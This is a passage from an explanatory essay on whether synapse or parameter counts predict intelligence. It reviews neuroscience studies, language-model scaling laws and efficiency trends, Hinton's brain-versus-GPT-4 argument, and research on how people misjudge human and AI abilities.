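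The correlations are small, with the strongest accounting for about 4% of the variation. The team also didn't count synapses. Even if sparser fibres mean fewer synapses per cubic millimetre, the total also depends on the size of the cortex. Someone with 10% more cortex and 10% fewer synapses per cubic millimetre would have almost the same total as the average person. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that denser wiring is better, but they don't show whether people with higher scores have more or fewer synapses.

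Direct measurements of neurons seem to show the opposite. *Large and fast human pyramidal neurons associate with intelligence* (Goriounova, Heyer and colleagues, 2018) studied apparently healthy cortex from the temporal lobe, at the side of the brain, which surgeons had to remove to reach epileptic tissue or tumours. The researchers traced every dendrite they could on 72 neurons from 25 patients. Patients with higher IQs tended to have neurons with longer dendrites (r = 0.51) and more branch points (r = 0.46).

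Longer dendrites have room for more synapses, so this is the best evidence here that people with more connections think better. But the researchers emphasise the neurons' speed. They built computer models of the 72 neurons and found that those with larger dendrites could time their signals to match faster changes in their inputs. The larger ones could follow changes of up to 400 or 500 cycles a second, compared with about 200 for the smaller ones. In recordings from living tissue, the electrical pulses of neurons from patients with IQs above 100 also slowed down less during rapid firing. Larger neurons may therefore help by responding more precisely, whether or not they have more synapses.

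With only 25 patients, a correlation of 0.51 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.14 to 0.75. The first MRI study of brain volume also reported a correlation of 0.51, and later studies with larger samples found one half as large. Half of the patients in Goriounova's study contributed only one or two neurons each, all from one small region, and most of those in the wider project had IQs below 100. A relationship among these patients may not hold for healthy people.

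A later study from the same university, *Verbal and General IQ Associate with Supragranular Layer Thickness and Cell Properties* (2021), may help explain how the two sets of results fit together. In surgical patients with higher IQs, the upper layers of the left temporal cortex were thicker and had larger neurons, but fewer of them per cubic millimetre. This lower density is similar to the sparser fibres that Genç's scans found in people with higher scores. The results agree only partly, because larger neurons with more branches would not obviously produce the less branched cortex that Genç's team inferred. The MRI measure averages over fibres throughout the cortex and may not track the branching of individual cells in one region.

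### Synapse loss in dementia

Alzheimer's disease provides the strongest evidence that the number of synapses matters. In 1991 Robert Terry and colleagues examined the brains of 15 people who had died with the disease and 9 people without it, all of whom had taken tests of mental ability. The test scores correlated strongly with the density of synapses in the cortex, but only weakly with plaques and tangles, the protein deposits that define the disease. Lent's group, which counted the neurons in the five women's brains, found that changes in cell numbers in Alzheimer's disease were related to dementia, not to plaques and tangles.

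The disease may also damage thinking in other ways, so the correlation doesn't prove that synapse loss causes all of the decline. It is still reasonable to think that synapse loss causes much of the decline, because neurons that have lost their connections can no longer pass on the signals that memory and reasoning depend on.

A healthy young person can lose half or more of the spines on some prefrontal neurons while becoming more capable, whereas people with Alzheimer's become less capable as they lose synapses. The most likely explanation is that normal pruning and the disease remove different connections. Pruning seems to spare those a person uses, but the disease also destroys connections that store memories and support skills. Losing useful connections harms thinking, but having more connections does not by itself improve it. A falling synapse count is therefore a good indicator of decline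 in a patient with Alzheimer's but is normal in a teenager.

Extra neurons and synapses could still be useful as spares. Pietschnig and colleagues mention the theory that a larger brain provides a reserve that protects people's abilities as they age. If so, when two people are equally intelligent at 40, the one with the larger brain might keep those abilities for longer.

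## Do AI models with more parameters perform better?

AI models allow a cleaner test of premise 3 than animals or people do, because developers can train several models that differ only in size. The larger models usually perform better. But the amount of training text also matters, and since 2022 developers have found many ways to improve performance without adding parameters.

### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss measures how wrong the predictions were. The loss for a token is −ln(0.5), or 0.69, if the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, and 2.30 if it gave it only 10%. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text, and a lower average means better predictions.

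A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's error to its parameters, training data and computation. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted the results to

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The second term is the error that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the error that comes from having read a limited amount of text. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

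The formula supports the modest form of premise 3, because raising N while D stays the same always lowers the predicted loss. But each increase helps less than the one before. Multiplying the parameters by ten cuts the second term by just over half and leaves the other two unchanged. That term is about 0.034 at a trillion parameters and about 0.007 at 100 trillion, the usual figure for the brain's connections. This hundredfold increase therefore lowers the predicted loss by less than 0.03.

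That calculation extrapolates far beyond the model sizes Hoffmann's team tested, and a small fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability. Still, the word "far" in the argument's conclusion is justified only if performance rises steeply with size, and this curve flattens as models grow.

### Gopher and Chinchilla

Training a model takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text, so developers with a fixed computing budget must use less text if they want more parameters. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase in computation on parameters. With ten times as much computation, a developer would use 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers took a similar approach. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, were both trained on about 300 billion tokens.

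Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team having used the same training schedule for every model, which made short training runs look worse than they needed to be. To test their own advice, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher. It had a quarter as many parameters and read more than four times as much text. The fitted formula gives these predictions:

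| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Gopher's main weakness was that it was trained on too little text. By this fit, adding any number of parameters could have lowered its loss by at most 0.052, slightly less than the gap between its loss and Chinchilla's.

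The smaller model, Chinchilla, also did better than Gopher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues reported that Chinchilla averaged 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla scored higher in 51 subjects and lower in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. It also beat a 530-billion-parameter model, more than seven times its size, on most of the tests given to both.

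This comparison covered only two large training runs, and Chinchilla also used a slightly better training algorithm. Because Chinchilla was trained on more text, that text may have included more of the test material, though the team gave less weight to the tests where this was most likely. Even so, the result makes it hard to justify ranking language models by parameter count only, let alone comparing a language model with a brain that way.

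The advice from Hoffmann's team amounts to about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a network with 100 trillion parameters would need 2 quadrillion tokens, about 1,400 times as many as Chinchilla was trained on.

### Small models with long training

The 20-to-1 rule minimises loss for a given training budget, but developers also pay to run a model after training. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes how developers therefore train small models on much more text than the rule recommends.

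By Hoffmann's formula, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss if it were trained on about 40 trillion tokens. Training it would take almost three times as much computation as training Chinchilla, but generating each token afterwards would take only a tenth as much. For a product with millions of users, the computation saved in generating text would outweigh the extra computation spent on training.

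According to *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), leading models train on up to 2,000 tokens per parameter, 100 times as many as the rule recommends. A modern model's parameter count therefore reflects both how capable its developer wants it to be and how much the developer wants to spend on running it.

### Total and active parameters

Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small network called a router picks a few of them for each token. A model's active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token, while its total parameters include all the experts.

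DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for each token. In DeepSeek's own tests, it did better on mathematics and programming than Meta's slightly older Llama 3.1, which uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 but uses about a tenth as many per token.

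The total parameter count is a better match for a count of synapses than the active count, since the brain doesn't use all its synapses at once either. It also seems to be a better guide to what a model knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared models' sizes with how many obscure facts they could recall. Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in recall, while active parameters accounted for 41%.

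But total parameter counts are a poor measure of progress over time. Hoffmann and colleagues mention Google's Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model from 2021 with 1.7 trillion parameters. It had slightly more parameters than the largest model in Li's 2026 sample of open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the parameters. Yet the Switch Transformer was a research system built before the first popular chatbots, and nobody would expect it to compete with the 2026 model.

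Closed labs generally don't publish their models' parameter counts. Outsiders try to infer them from a model's price and speed, which leaves an uncertainty of at least a factor of two. Li infers them from factual recall, with a margin of about a factor of three in either direction, and finds that several closed models are plausibly larger than any open-weight one. People who compare the brain with a leading commercial model are therefore usually guessing the model's parameter count as well as the brain's connection count.

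### Capability per parameter

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much performance developers get from each parameter. They defined a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective number of parameters is how many a reference model would need to get the same test scores. If a model with 2 billion parameters does as well as a reference model with 6 billion, its density is 6 divided by 2, or 3.

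To build the reference scale, the team trained a series of small models with the same method and fitted a curve relating size to loss. They then used existing open models to relate loss to scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They could then work backwards from any model's score to its loss, and from that loss to its effective size.

Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For instance, MiniCPM-1, a 2.4-billion-parameter model released in February 2024, matched or beat Mistral-7B, which was released about four months earlier and was almost three times as large. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes a later analysis that covered February 2023 to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. At that rate, density rises more than a hundredfold in two years, so the best open models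 at the end of that period needed less than a hundredth as many parameters as those at the start to get the same scores.

Some of that gain may come from developers focusing on the kinds of questions in popular tests. The reference models were also tiny, with at most 0.8 billion parameters, so the effective sizes of larger models are extrapolated. Xiao and colleagues note that the growth rate depends on the choice of tests and reference models. But even if the true rate is much lower, a hundredfold difference in parameters between two models from different years doesn't show which is more capable.

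Li's study shows that this trend does not extend to every ability. He put together 1,400 questions about facts that a model cannot work out from other knowledge, such as the year a particular museum opened. Specifying one year out of the last 500 requires about 9 bits of information, which a model has to store. Better training can't remove that need, whereas a skill such as arithmetic can take up less space if the model learns a general method instead of many separate examples.

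Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size accounted for 91% of the variation in factual recall. The more important result is that newer models recalled no more than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. Li dropped questions that a more capable model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which inflated the 91% figure but does not obviously explain why newer models did no better.

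A language model's parameter count is a good guide to how many obscure facts it can store, but a much poorer guide to how well it reasons. Even for facts, each tenfold increase in parameters adds about the same number of percentage points to accuracy, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion helps about as much as going from 100 billion to a trillion.

### Reasoning at the time of use

Since 2024, developers have also improved models by letting them write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step uses the same parameters again, so the model can do more computation on a hard question without being larger. Developers teach models to do this well through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts.

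The scaling laws above describe only the first stage, pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his post, includes these figures for OpenAI models, with scores on Anthropic's own index of capability:

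| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

These losses are on a different scale from Chinchilla's. GPT-4o and o1 were equally good at predicting text, but o1, which reasons before answering, scored 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 predicted text best of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Even a formula that predicted loss perfectly from parameters and text would not have predicted these differences in score.

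Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores come from tests with different settings. It also reports an estimate from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell four to ten times faster from the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, without a matching acceleration in measured capability.

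Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who gives pretraining a larger role. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki argues that the other methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. The table is compatible with that view, since o1 could hardly have reasoned well without the knowledge it gained in pretraining. Kaplan agrees that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But their disagreement is about loss, which already reflects the amount of text and the quality of the method as well as the number of parameters.

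Reasoning seems to have sped up progress overall. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on a combined index of many tests rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models.

### Algorithmic progress

"Algorithmic progress" refers to improvements in methods that let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the name is slightly misleading because the usual estimates also include better training data. It concludes that the computation needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year.

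Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* examines three that all imply costs halve every six to eight months. Two are about training a model and the third is about running one, so the essay argues that their agreement is largely a coincidence. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* proposes a much higher figure for how quickly later models match an earlier one. A commenter objects that some of the earlier models in that analysis used unusually large amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods, so they were easy to overtake with less computation.

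Patel and Han separated the effects of data and methods by training and testing small models with different combinations of the published training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data cut the computation required by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year.

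That is well below the other estimates, but it covers only the pretraining of very small models. Patel and Han add that many improvements in model design were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models cannot measure.

Recent Anthropic models show the effect at full scale. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan wrote that most Claude models from 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new records, and he credited rapid algorithmic progress. In 2022, Hoffmann's team calculated that the best model size for about that much compute was up to a trillion parameters.

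A parameter's contribution to performance changes from year to year, so no fixed number of parameters is equivalent to one synapse. This also complicates forecasts based on brain size.

### Why size helps at all

More parameters give a model more storage, but storage doesn't obviously help with a puzzle that requires no facts. Scott Alexander's *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?*, published in Astral Codex Ten, discusses a pattern-completion question from an IQ test. A gifted beginner may do better on such puzzles than someone who has practised on thousands of them and stored many more patterns. Alexander therefore looks for an explanation other than the number of stored patterns.

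His best answer begins with superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using each neuron for several concepts. Each concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons, and the patterns partly overlap. When a network has too few neurons, the patterns overlap so much that using one concept disturbs others.

A larger network can keep its concepts further apart, so they interfere less with each other. One can think of each concept as a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. If the directions are random, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√n for n neurons, where 0 means no interference and 1 means the concepts are identical. The overlap is about 0.1 with 100 neurons and 0.01 with 10,000, so reducing the interference tenfold takes a hundred times as many neurons.

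Alexander suggests that less interference between concepts should make the search for solutions more accurate. To solve a hard puzzle, a person has to try many possible solutions before the brain's representation of the problem fades into noise. Less interference should make that representation last longer.

A friend he quotes adds that a larger network can represent more candidate solutions, much as using more and shorter straight lines allows a closer fit to a curve. A network just large enough to solve a problem may have only one arrangement of weights that does so. A bigger network has many, so training is more likely to find one. In the friend's account, which they call speculative, a network learns by representing many guesses at once and gradually giving more weight to the better ones.

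This is a plausible explanation of why size helps, and language models do represent many more concepts than they have neurons. But it also implies that size is not the only factor. Interference depends on how well training has arranged the concepts as well as on how much room there is, and a good search method can succeed with fewer candidates. Alexander's explanation therefore supports size comparisons between networks that learn in the same way, but gives no reason to expect a brain with a hundred times as many connections to outperform a machine that learns differently.

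### Hinton's inference

Hinton's 2023 comparison of GPT-4 with the brain has four steps:

1. The brain has at least a hundred times as many connections as the technology behind ChatGPT.
2. GPT-4 knows hundreds of times more than any one person.
3. The model therefore holds far more knowledge per connection. If "hundreds" means 200, it holds at least 20,000 times as much.
4. The likely reason is that it has a better learning algorithm.

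Hinton qualified the last step with a "maybe" in the interview that Hamilton reports. By October 2023 he was more confident, saying in a panel discussion recorded by the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM, 2023) that digital systems can "pack a lot more knowledge into a lot fewer weights" and are probably "just a better form of intelligence". He suggested that digital intelligence uses too much energy for evolution to have produced it.

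The second step is based on impression rather than measurement, but few people would dispute that GPT-4 could answer factual questions on many more subjects than any one person. If that step is right, the first three steps count against the ambitious form of premise 3. Li's results strengthen this evidence, because factual knowledge depends more directly on a language model's number of parameters than any other ability does.

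But broad knowledge is only one part of intelligence. Pietro Perona, a computer vision researcher at Caltech, said on the same panel that an app could recognise about 100,000 species of plants and animals, but no machine came close to even a poor biologist at designing an experiment and interpreting the results. AI systems have since become much better at research, so his example no longer describes their limits, but recognising species and designing experiments are still different abilities. Many of the brain's connections also support seeing, moving and controlling the body, abilities that a count of facts leaves out.

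A bigger problem with the fourth step is that the model was trained on far more text than a person reads. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for two hours a day over 60 years gets through about 660 million words, or nearly 900 million tokens. Chinchilla was trained on about 1,600 times as much, and GPT-4 came out a year later. A model trained on more than a thousand times as much text as a person reads could hold hundreds of times more knowledge, even if it learned less from each page.

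Knowledge per connection is a poor measure of how well a learning method works. People have so little experience per connection that the ratio would be low however well they learned.

Part of the machine's advantage may also come from sharing knowledge between copies. Developers can run many identical copies of a model, and Hamilton reports that Hinton says these copies can share what they have learned almost instantly. A thousand people who each read different books and then merged their memories would know far more than any one person, without being better at learning.

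Hinton has answered the related objection that people need far fewer examples than machines. On the panel, he said that earlier comparisons had set "what an MIT undergraduate can learn from not much data" against a network that started from nothing. He argued that if the undergraduate and a trained language model both attempt a new task, the numbers of examples they need are much closer. The student learns quickly because of what they already know, and a model can have similarly rich prior knowledge.

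That comparison starts after training, though, and the model needed vastly more text than the student to get that far.

The Chinchilla formula roughly estimates how well a network would perform if it were trained on only as much text as one person reads. With a billion training tokens, limited text adds 1.24 to the loss, so the loss could not fall below 2.93 even with unlimited parameters. At that loss, the network's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 19 equally likely tokens, compared with about 7 for Chinchilla. The estimate extends the formula to less text than Hoffmann's team used, and it ignores what people learn by listening, looking and acting. Still, it suggests that the standard method of training language models works very well with enormous amounts of text but poorly with as little as one person reads.

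## Do people overestimate human intelligence?

The connection-count argument concludes that humans are far more intelligent than AI models. People may accept that conclusion easily because they already have too high an opinion of human intelligence. Discussions of this possibility often run three claims together:

- Individuals overrate themselves compared with other people.
- People overrate humans compared with animals or machines.
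- People change the standard when a machine meets it.

People can overestimate their own intelligence compared with other people's without overestimating human intelligence compared with AI. Suppose 100 people take a test and score 50 points on average, while a machine scores 60. Each person knows the machine's score but believes that they scored 55 and that people in general averaged 45. All 100 rate themselves above average, and they can't all be right. Yet each of them also thinks that people are 15 points behind the machine, when the real difference is 10, so they underestimate humans as a group.

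### What overestimating a species would mean

To find out whether people overrate humans compared with a machine, researchers need both actual scores and people's beliefs about those scores, on the same task:

error = (believed human score − believed machine score) − (actual human score − actual machine score)

A positive result means people overestimate humans relative to the machine. In the example above, the error is (45 − 60) − (50 − 60) = −5. The same calculation works for animals. Someone who assumes that a bumblebee cannot recognise by sight an object it has only touched overestimates the human lead on that task, even if they judge human ability correctly.

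The calculation needs a specific task, group of people and machine. It can't be done for intelligence as a whole until people agree on which tasks to include and how much each one matters. Someone can be wrong to think that people know more facts than a leading language model, yet right that people need far less text to learn a language. Beliefs about machines also go out of date, so one that was accurate for the chatbots of 2023 may greatly underestimate those of 2026.

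### Rating oneself above average

Most people rate themselves above the average person, a tendency psychologists call the better-than-average effect. *65% of Americans believe they are above average in intelligence* (Heck, Simons and Chabris, 2018) describes two surveys that tested this effect, one by telephone in 2009 and one online in 2011. The researchers asked 2,821 people how far they agreed that they were more intelligent than the average person. When the researchers adjusted the answers to match the US population, 65% agreed, 23% disagreed and the rest did not know.

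IQ scores are spread evenly around the average, so only about half of people can be above it. If everyone means the same thing by "intelligent" and "average", at least 15 people in every 100 must be wrong to think they are above average.

These errors differed by education. About 73% of graduates said they were above average, although older data suggest that 81% to 84% of graduates are. Among people without a degree, 55% said so in the telephone survey and 62% online. Heck and colleagues compared these figures with an estimate that 47% of people with only a high school education are above average, and concluded that people without degrees tended to overrate themselves. But some people without degrees had attended college, so the true figure for the whole group may be higher than 47%.

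People may also disagree about who the average person is. Kim, Kwon and Chiu (2017), in *The Better-Than-Average Effect*, asked participants to compare themselves with an average person, a typical person, and people at the 40th, 50th and 60th percentiles of ability. They argue that people often take "average" to mean below the middle of the range, and that their interpretation depends on how difficult they think the ability is. If every American pictured someone at the 35th percentile, 65% could correctly say they were more intelligent. Heck and colleagues add that people may judge themselves on the aspect of intelligence they are best at. The 65% figure is therefore good evidence of how Americans describe themselves, but weaker evidence of how many are mistaken.

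### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who did worst on tests overrated themselves most, while those who did best slightly underrated themselves. They argued that people who lack a skill are also unable to recognise that they lack it.

Critics reply that much of this pattern could be a statistical artefact. Suppose that people estimate their own IQ as follows:

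estimate = 107.5 + 0.3 × (IQ − 100) + random error

On average, people overestimate their IQ by 7.5 points, and their estimates correlate only weakly with their real IQ. The lowest-scoring quarter has an average IQ of about 81 but an average estimate of 102, which is 21 points too high. The highest-scoring quarter averages 119 and estimates 113, which is 6 points too low. This pattern looks like the Dunning-Kruger effect, even though the formula relating estimates to IQ is the same for everyone and the random errors are equally large at every level of ability. Luck adds to the pattern, because someone who has a bad day may score in the lowest quarter even though their estimate is right for a normal day.

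*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning by Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski that the usual graphs of the Dunning-Kruger effect can mislead. It also cites a 2021 study by Jansen and others that addressed such objections and still found the effect among more than 3,000 people in tests of grammar and logical reasoning.

Fernandes's team reanalysed the logical reasoning data with a model that separates a general tendency to overrate oneself from "noise", which weakens the link between people's skill and their estimates. A noise value of 1 means estimates rise fully in step with skill, and higher values mean they rise too little. The team found a value of 1.78. Their model allows for luck in the test scores, so luck alone does not explain the result. But the formula above also produces estimates that rise too little with ability, without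 assuming that low ability makes people worse judges. The data therefore support the claim that low scorers overrate themselves more, but they don't establish that Kruger and Dunning's explanation is correct.

The size of the overestimate also varies. *Less-Intelligent and Unaware* mentions a study in which people overestimated their intelligence by as much as 30 IQ points. It notes that if everyone overestimated by a similar amount, their estimates would still rank them roughly correctly.

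### Logic problems with and without ChatGPT

Fernandes and colleagues also tested how well people judge their own results when they use AI. Their test is closer to the second claim than a survey asking people whether they are above average, because participants estimated how many questions they had answered correctly rather than how they ranked against others. Someone who overestimates their own score may also overestimate people in general.

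In the first experiment, 246 people solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the Law School Admission Test, the US entrance exam for law schools. They had to consult ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-4o model, at least once per problem. On average, they answered 13.0 correctly but thought they had got 16.5 right. For the second experiment, the researchers recruited 500 people and analysed the results of 452. They promised extra money for accurate estimates and added a group that worked without AI.

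| Group in the second experiment | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Without ChatGPT (207 people) | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, overstates these results. People without AI overrated themselves just as much, so ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount. The first experiment found a larger bias than in Jansen's data, but this comparison is less reliable because those data came from a separate study.

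ChatGPT seemed to remove the Dunning-Kruger effect. In both experiments, the noise value for people using it was close to 1. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have made people about equally skilled without making them more aware of how well they were doing. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more, although the correlation was only about 0.2.

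On other tasks, people can underestimate themselves. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-point final test. On average, they scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than they had predicted, whether or not they had trained with an AI assistant. This is a reason not to assume that people generally overrate themselves, even in studies of people who use AI.

### Work labelled as AI-made

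Many researchers have tested whether people judge work less favourably when they think a machine made it. If people do, they may be overrating humans compared with machines.

Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 students at a Chinese university to rate the logic of two passages on a scale from 1 to 5. The passages came from versions of the same student's paper about critical thinking among Chinese children, and Baidu's chatbot Wenxin Yiyan wrote one while the student wrote the other. Students who first heard a short lecture on logical argument gave the AI's passage 3.46 on average and the student's 3.78. Those who did not hear the lecture gave the AI's passage 3.56 and the student's 4.20.

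The passages had no labels, but at least 90% of the students guessed which one came from AI. In a second study with 233 volunteers, those who thought more highly of AI's logic tended to rate its passage more favourably relative to the student's. Cun and colleagues attribute this to anthropocentrism, the habit of treating humans as the standard for judging other minds.

Their results could have other explanations. The student's passage may simply have been better than the AI's. The AI's had a clearer structure but used made-up evidence, while the student's was livelier but opinionated and poorly reasoned. The students rating the passages also gave their opinions of AI writing afterward, so disliking the AI's passage may have lowered those opinions.

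A stronger design gives everyone the same text and changes only the label. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt used this design in mid-2024 with 3,861 British adults chosen to represent the population (*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, 2025). Participants read a news article about universal basic income, and about half saw a statement at the end that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's average accuracy rating by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, about 4% of the scale's range. It also reduced interest in the policy, but not support for it. The penalty was smaller among people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

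Studies of creative writing have found similar results. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments that Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans conducted with about 27,000 participants between March 2023 and June 2024. Telling readers that AI was involved lowered their ratings by 6.2% on average. The researchers tried describing the AI in more human terms and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty. In one experiment, readers found even prize-winning stories by human authors less appealing when told AI had written them.

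Two studies from 2026 did not find this penalty. In *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 people read a story of about 200 words with a human label, an AI label or no label. The labels had no reliable effect on ratings of creativity, enjoyment or originality. But with about 85 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it could easily have missed a small penalty.

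In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated relationship advice from AI above advice from humans, even when the labels were swapped. But about 31% of participants failed a check of whether they remembered the task, and many may have paid little attention to the labels. The studies used different texts and methods, so their results don't show that the penalty has faded since 2024.

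Labelling a partner as a human or a bot can also change how people behave. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. Participants played against a person or a bot, and the researchers sometimes misinformed them about which it was. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when participants knew they were playing against a bot.

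People may penalize AI for reasons other than overrating human intelligence. Readers in 2024 had good reason to be cautious about the accuracy of a chatbot's article, since chatbots sometimes invented facts. Players may feel less obliged to cooperate with a bot, however clever they think it is. Readers of fiction may care whether a person meant what they wrote. According to Michigan Ross, Berg's team found that people saw AI writing as less authentic, which is different from seeing it as less intelligent. Todasco and Cesare found that people enjoyed a story more when they thought it had taken more effort.

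The evidence for anthropocentrism is clearer in visual art. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports that people liked the same artwork less, and found it less creative and awe-inspiring, when it was labelled as AI-made. The penalty was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. That belief might affect ratings even if people used the label only as information about quality, but a judgement of the artwork itself should depend on what is in front of them.

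The most direct evidence for the second claim comes from a survey that used no labels. According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on 20 traits. Respondents rated humans higher on all 20, including "doing computations" and "remembering things". If they took "doing computations" to mean arithmetic, they were clearly wrong, because computers are much faster and more accurate. However, they rated humans only slightly higher on such traits, and much higher on traits such as having a sense of humour or feeling love.

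### The AI effect

Santoro and Monin's main experiments tested the third claim, that people change the standard when a machine meets it. They had noticed that when AI programs beat the best human players at the board game Go, people tended to talk about what AI still could not do. The researchers suspected that people felt their uniqueness was threatened and would respond by redefining what makes someone human.

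Santoro and Monin divided their 20 traits into ten that humans share with AI, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces, and ten that are distinctively human, such as having beliefs, being moral and having relationships. About 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or the remarkable attributes of trees, then rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human traits as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Santoro and Monin called this the AI effect.

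In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report finding it in four experiments with nearly 5,000 people in total. Simmons adds that in one experiment, telling participants that AI was improving was enough to produce it.

These experiments support only part of the claim about changing standards. The researchers expected people to downgrade the traits that humans share with AI, but they did not. Those who read the AI article considered logic as essential to being human as the other participants did. The experiments also asked about being human, not about being intelligent. Someone can decide that love matters more to being human without changing their mind about whether a machine that solves logic problems is intelligent. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT became widely known, and SPSP leaves open whether people who now use such tools every day still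 feel threatened.

Changing the standard for intelligence can be fair. Skill at arithmetic was once a reasonable proxy for intelligence because people who were good at it tended to be good at other mental tasks too. A calculator is good at arithmetic but can do little else, so people have a reason to stop using arithmetic to judge machines. The change is unfair if people hold machines to a standard they would not apply to themselves. Monin's example is that people dismiss each advance in AI as "just mimicry and pattern matching", even though humans also learn by imitation and often rely on mental shortcuts.

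Contact with AI can also lower people's opinion of humans. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research on robots with humanlike emotions. The researchers reasoned that people might group such a robot with humans but think it has less of a mind, which would lower their view of real people. They found this effect with an emotionally humanlike robot, but a robot with superhuman abilities raised people's view of humans.

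### Overrating machines

People also overestimate what machines can do. In Fernandes's first experiment, about 59% of participants relied heavily on ChatGPT, pasting in questions and accepting its answers uncritically. Aalto University reports that most users rarely wrote more than one prompt per question. On its own, ChatGPT answered an average of 13.65 of the 20 questions correctly, so about a third of its answers were wrong.

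Relying on ChatGPT was still a sensible way to get a better score, since people without AI averaged only 9.7. People who used ChatGPT did slightly worse on average than ChatGPT alone, so some would have done better by trusting it more. Their mistake was overestimating how accurate its answers were.

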